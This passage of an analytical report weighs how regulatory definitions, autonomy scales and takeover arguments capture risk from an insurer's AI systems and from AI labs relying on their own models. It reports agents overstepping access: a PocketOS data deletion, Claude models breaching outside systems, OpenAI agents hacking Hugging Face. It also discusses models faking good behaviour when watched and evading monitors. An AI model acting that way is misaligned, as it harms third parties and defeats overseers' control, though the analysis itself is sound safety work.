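The definition would probably cover the IT agent, since its privileged access to the servers should be enough. Another attribute may not apply, because it covers only software "designed to run with elevated privilege", and the agent got its administrator account for convenience, not by design. The definition would not cover the claims adviser, which can only read files. NIST explains that the definition depends on the software's properties and not on the context in which people use it, and the adviser is dangerous only because of how the examiners use it.

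The definition covers software that the US government manages, so it doesn't bind the insurer. It dates from 2021, so anyone who must comply should check how agencies apply it now.

#### High-impact AI in the US

OMB, the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, and to stop using it if they can't meet the minimum requirements and have no waiver. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This can apply whether or not a human oversees the decision. ML Strategies (2025) lists access to insurance among the relevant interests in its summary of the policy, so the claims adviser would be a strong candidate for the high-impact category if a federal agency ran it.

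Whether an AI tool counts as high-impact can depend on how an agency judges its own reviewers. In August 2026, the government's personnel office, OPM, told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That principle is reasonable if officials actually carry out such a review. The insurer's examiners wouldn't meet that condition, since they miss 85% of planted errors, but an agency that never ran such a test could easily believe that its own officials do. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still escape the requirements.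 Agencies often conclude that AI isn't high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly.

The policy was still in force in August, when OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* applied it. The policy exempts small, short pilots from the minimum requirements, though agencies should follow them where practicable. People form habits during a pilot, so if an agency waits until the pilot ends to apply the requirements, its reviewers may already have stopped checking. The IT agent would probably not count as high-impact, because intranet repairs are not a basis for decisions about people's rights.

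#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only minor work, such as sorting documents, and doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret it narrowly. Software that points a caseworker to the relevant law may qualify, but software that makes a recommendation on the particular case doesn't, because it plays a decisive role.

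This is stricter than OPM's approach, because a supplier can't avoid the rules by requiring a human to review the output. It will sometimes burden an adviser whose reviewers do their job well, but nobody has to rely on an organization's own account of how carefully its staff check the output.

The list covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for health and life insurance, but the draft places the handling of health insurance claims outside it. The claims adviser would plainly fail the test for the exception, but the test applies only to systems on the list. None of the insurer's three systems would be high-risk. Software much like the claims adviser would be on the list if a benefits office used it to judge who is eligible for support.

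Another gap is that classification depends on the purpose the supplier states, including in its advertising, rather than on how customers use the system. The European Commission notes that a customer who changes the purpose can take on the supplier's duties. If the insurer began using the adviser's output to set premiums, it could become responsible for a high-risk system.

The rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them from August 2026, as reported in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's guidelines, published as a draft in May, won't be binding even in their final form.

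#### Critical or important functions in EU finance

Only one of the four definitions already binds the insurer, the one in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, although parts of the EU AI Act also apply already. The Digital Operational Resilience Act defines a function as critical or important if its disruption would materially impair the firm's finances or the continuity of its services, or if its failure or defective performance would materially impair the firm's compliance with financial law. At a health insurer, deciding on treatment and paying bills would almost certainly qualify, so the claims adviser and the payment approver would both support critical functions.

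The definition identifies work that the insurer couldn't do without well enough, but it doesn't distinguish the adviser, whose errors almost nobody stops, from the payment approver, whose errors auditors find in two days. It could also miss the IT agent, because the insurer would classify the agent's function, and maintaining the staff intranet isn't critical, even though the agent's account gives it access to far more than that function needs. The account would still break the rules, because another article of the same law requires firms to limit access to what approved work needs.

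| Definition | What it catches best | Status in December 2026 | Catches at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical software (US) | Privileged access | Published in 2021, for software the US government manages | IT agent |
| High-impact AI (US) | Output that decisions rest on | Applies to US federal agencies | Claims adviser, if someone tests the examiners |
| Materially influencing a decision (EU AI Act) | Recommendations on individual cases, within listed uses | Applies from December 2027 | None of the three |
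| Critical or important function (EU finance) | Work the firm can't do without | Applies to the insurer since January 2025 | Claims adviser and payment approver |

No definition in the table covers both the claims adviser and the IT agent, the two systems that scored 3. The definitions serve different purposes, so this isn't a fault in them, but the insurer could comply with every rule that applies to it and still miss one of its two most serious problems.

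### Levels of autonomy

Another way to simplify is to rank systems by how independently they work. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs everything, at level 2 a collaborator, and at level 3 a consultant whom the agent asks for advice. At level 4 the user is an approver who steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off, and at level 5 an observer who has only activity logs and an emergency switch.

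On this scale, the claims adviser and the IT agent would both be at level 4, since each prepares the work and waits for approval. But the claims adviser has a reviewer who misses most errors and no power to act, while the IT agent has a careful reviewer and the power to delete everything. The payment approver would be at level 5, although it is the safest.

Feng and colleagues' framework allows for this. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designed the agent to operate without its user, and they deliberately treat the agent's tools as a separate matter. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision. They also list meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4, and point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none. Using the level as a measure of risk loses information,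 because the level describes the design and stays the same when examiners stop reading files.

Their proposed way of measuring autonomy has the same limit. An evaluator would run the agent on test tasks without help, then add help gradually until it succeeded often enough. This shows how much help the agent needs, but the insurer has to know how closely its examiners check the AI's advice. They are most likely to stop checking an adviser that rarely needs help.

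Other scales merge more distinctions into each level. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes four dimensions of authority and then combines them into five levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, notes that people may rely too heavily on an agent even at level 1, so a low level doesn't prove that anyone is checking the agent's work. The scales also define their levels differently. On one scale described in that paper, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2, while on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is a "consultant" at level 3. A supplier's claim that its product is "level 3" therefore means little unless the supplier names the scale.

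A single scale is still useful because a board can understand it quickly and it makes developers decide what they expect the user to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites the levels of driving automation as proof that a simple scale can support both regulation and industry practice. Driving may be an easier case, though, because every car on the same road can do similar damage, while two agents at the same level may differ greatly in what they can access.

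Feng and colleagues also suggest a use for their scale that avoids some of these problems. An independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. If the developer added a tool that could change a database, the certificate could lapse until someone had reviewed the agent again. The insurer could adopt that rule without certificates by repeating its assessment whenever a system gets a new tool or account.

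A simple method matters most when an organization has too many systems to examine properly. If the insurer had 300 systems and a full assessment of each took three days, one person would need about four years to assess them all. The insurer could start with one quick question for each route: whether the system may decide anything important, whether someone would normally stop a wrong output, and whether the system can change or send anything beyond its task. At 15 minutes a system, this would take 75 hours, and any system with a worrying answer would be listed for a full assessment. Managers are most likely to be too optimistic about whether someone would stop a wrong output, so the insurer should also fully assess a few randomly chosen systems that raised no concern.

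## Judging when mistakes stop being correctable

If the health insurer lost its customer records and their backups, it might never recover them, but other insurers would hear about it and check their own backups. In most irreversible failures, one organization can't undo the harm, but others still have a chance to avoid the same failure. Researchers disagree about whether AI could cause a failure that leaves nobody with another chance, and about whether it would happen at a single moment or build up over years of small steps.

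### The first critical try

The best-known argument that mistakes stop being correctable at a single moment is *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Yudkowsky argues that developers must get such a system's aims right on the "first critical try", the first time it operates at a level where the wrong aims would lead it to kill everyone. A try is critical in this sense only if failure would leave nobody to try again, which is narrower than the sense that fits the insurer's IT agent. A company can have ten systems that are critical in the broader sense, suffer a disaster with one of them and learn from it.

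Yudkowsky expects that researchers with a century and unlimited retries would solve the problem. Suppose each design for a safe system has a 20% chance of working. Engineers who can test ten unrelated designs and survive the failures have an 89% chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 20% for engineers who get only one try.

Developers will have learned something from weaker systems, but Yudkowsky gives a good reason to expect this to help less than usual. They have to train and test a system at a level of capability where its mistakes do little harm, then rely on it at a level where they could be fatal. Some problems may appear only at the higher level. For example, a stronger system might work out that its developers are watching and pretend to behave well. Its test results would look the same as those of a weaker system that passed honestly because it couldn't pretend.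 Yudkowsky also argues that developers can't just stick to weak systems, because somebody else will build a strong one.

The argument is more persuasive if AI improves very quickly. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) predicts that AI with human-level generality will soon lead to AI far beyond that level. It cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the best players. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise against itself millions of times, so progress in running a laboratory or a company may be slower.

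Even if AI improves slowly, there could be a first system whose failure could not be corrected. But each system would resemble the one before it, so most of the lessons would carry over. The two sides could therefore agree that a first critical try exists and still disagree about how much people can learn from earlier tries, and whether anyone would recognize the critical one in time.

### Losing control without a decisive moment

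*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes in two parts how things could go wrong with AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks this would probably not happen through a sudden takeover by a malicious AI. In the first part, AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. A police force wants less crime but measures reported crime, and the easiest way to lower that figure may be to discourage people from reporting. As AI systems run more of the economy, the figures improve while the things people care about get worse. People also find it harder to work out what has gone wrong, because they depend on the same systems to investigate.

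In the second part of Christiano's story, training produces some systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as this serves them. The world gradually comes to rely on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack could then start a sudden breakdown that nobody can stop.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if no AI seeks influence. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well, it argues, partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or content, much like some oil-rich states today. This could happen without anyone intending it, because an employer who replaces workers with cheaper AI is acting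 sensibly, and one who refuses may lose to competitors.

This case is stronger for requiring neither a hostile machine nor a sudden leap in ability. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the means of reversing the process weaken as it unfolds, so people may be unable to reverse it even if it is slow enough for them to notice. A strike, for example, works only while the employer needs the strikers. Christiano similarly argued in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that once people have handed most of their work to AI, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems could prevent them from taking it back. Correction is therefore easiest at the start, when there is little visible harm to justify it.

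AI takeover and human dependence on AI may both be real dangers, at different times. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are still too unreliable for a takeover. But making them reliable will mostly mean rebuilding human work around them, and Skorburg worries more about that than about a takeover.

### Which picture the three routes support

| How a system becomes critical | Warning beforehand | What it supports |
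|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | A date, a document and a chance to refuse | Either picture, depending on the size of the grant |
| De facto dependence | None, unless someone tests the reviewers | Gradual loss of control |
| Operational access | Often none | A single critical moment |
| Many organizations relying on one model | None that a single organization can see | Slow growth with a sudden end |

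Formal grants of authority offer the most hope for correction because people can refuse them. Yudkowsky's first example of a critical try is a system explicitly authorized to build microscopic machines. That authorization would be a single, dated decision that people could debate beforehand. Many small grants, like Utah's steps from letting a system renew prescriptions to letting it start them, are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

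Of the three, de facto dependence most clearly supports the view that mistakes stop being correctable gradually. Reviewers check an AI system less as it improves, without ever deciding to stop, so a society that lost control this way might be unable to say what year it happened.

An AI system's access can change in a day. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data went from a routine task to an irreversible one as soon as it found a token in a file. This fits Yudkowsky's worry about a single moment, though the damage was limited enough that many people could still learn from it. Most of his other examples involve a system that gets onto the internet without permission or takes over other computers.

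When many organisations rely on the same AI system, their dependence can grow gradually until they can no longer cope with its failure. Suppose 100 equally busy hospitals in a region use the same system to schedule treatment. If it fails, each hospital that can still schedule by hand can treat its own patients and 25% more, so the region copes as long as at least 80 hospitals keep that skill. If five hospitals a year let it lapse, the region can still cope after four years but not after five. The twenty-first hospital to let the skill lapse leaves the region unable to cope with a failure, but its managers have the same reasons as those of the twentieth, and the software is running normally when they decide. The hospitals find this out only when the system fails or when they practise for a failure together.

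In this example people can recover, because the hospitals can retrain staff after a terrible few months. A failure would be permanent only if it also destroyed the means of recovery, and neither side has shown at what level of reliance that would happen.

### How much AI developers rely on their own AI

AI developers are a good test case because both accounts could apply to them. AI that helps build its successor could cause the rapid improvement that Yudkowsky fears, while the developers hand over their own work one task at a time.

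In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person only supervises. The estimate is one of a set of figures that Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

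The two percentages measure who does the work, which isn't the same as dependence. A 90% share would be no cause for alarm if engineers read all the code carefully and could write it themselves, but even 50% would be if they approved it unread. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many planted errors its engineers catch and how much they get done in a week without Claude. A model's mistaken view of its own role could also affect the 26% figure. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude investigated how staff carried out a sample of about 15,000 tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated the work was.

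OpenAI's figures measure ability more directly than reliance. In November, the company estimated that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models. People still have to finish or redo more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which probably helps them keep their skills. But they will be most tempted to stop checking the agents' work where the agents do best. Watching training runs is one way a developer might notice that a new model is going wrong, so relying on agents to do it could remove a safeguard as well as save time.

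Of the three, formal authority has shifted least to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. At Anthropic, Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. This offers limited reassurance, because a manager can keep the right to pause a project while relying on agents to choose the experiments and summarize the results. AI could also greatly speed up research before any task was fully automated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, raised this objection to Anthropic's argument in its February *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

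We know the least about operational access. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or at least 21,000 actions. Another system examines finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends around 50 to people. Like an override rate, these figures don't show how many dangerous actions got through. They also don't show what the agents could have done with their accounts.

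Outsiders can check little of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw extensive private data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be read in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

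Insiders and evaluators can disagree about whether a model has already passed a warning level. Anthropic's August risk report treated a doubling of the pace of progress, relative to the pace before AI began to speed it up, as a sign that self-improving AI might become a problem. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company concluded this hadn't happened but was "less confident" in that conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement suggests that not everyone may recognize an important threshold when a developer reaches it, though it doesn't mean that AI development has become uncorrectable.

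### The objection that a capable enough AI could take what it needs

The three routes begin when people grant a system a right, stop checking its work or hand over a password. Yudkowsky's argument suggests that a sufficiently capable system might not need them to do any of this, because it could break into computers, earn or steal money and persuade people to help it. An organization that had refused it every right and credential would then be no safer than one that hadn't.

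Unauthorized actions by AI systems in 2026 make this harder to dismiss. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during security tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

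However, the models' existing access still made a difference, and none of the five cases shows a model breaking out of a properly closed system. The UK institute had deliberately switched on internet access for its tests. In the other four incidents, a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet, although its instructions described a simulation without a connection.

The time to detection also varied for reasons that people controlled. Anthropic didn't find one of the four incidents, from January 2026, until August because its first search missed the relevant transcripts (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). OpenAI's automated monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but they weren't running during the tests (MINT Research, *Agent Risks and Oversight*, 2026). OpenAI may have had even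 more time, since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes inside the company to May, about two months before agents began hacking other companies.

Withholding access from an AI system can leave it with more steps to take before it can do serious harm, which gives monitors more chances to notice. As a rough illustration, suppose a system needs five steps, such as finding a password, reaching the internet and copying itself to another computer. If monitors have a 30% chance of noticing each step, they have an 83% chance of noticing at least one. If the system already has the access that three of the steps would have given it, only two steps remain and the chance falls to 51%, so withholding that access is well worthwhile. But if the system hides so well that monitors have only a 2% chance of noticing each step, the chance of noticing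 at least one is about 10% with five steps and 4% with two. Limits on access still help in that case, but not enough to rely on.

The objection therefore holds only for a system that can evade almost all monitoring, so an organization needs to know whether its system can.

### A low-risk judgement with a short life

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that a model's aims differ from those its developers intended. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of the safeguards and the training in good behaviour. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"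 and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR had no obvious reason to play down the safeguards, so its verdict is good evidence that the safeguards weren't yet strong enough to justify a low rating by themselves.

A judgement that relies on models' limited abilities holds only until those abilities improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in November that the abilities most useful for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that abilities might change suddenly with scale. Cotra goes further and argues that nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk even for the next few months,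 because AI that improves itself might advance abruptly (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

When an organization replaces the model behind an agent with a better one, the agent keeps the same written authority, reviewers and accounts, so an inventory of all three would show no change. But the new model may be able to do far more with the same access, so the organization should repeat its tests before giving it the old model's credentials.
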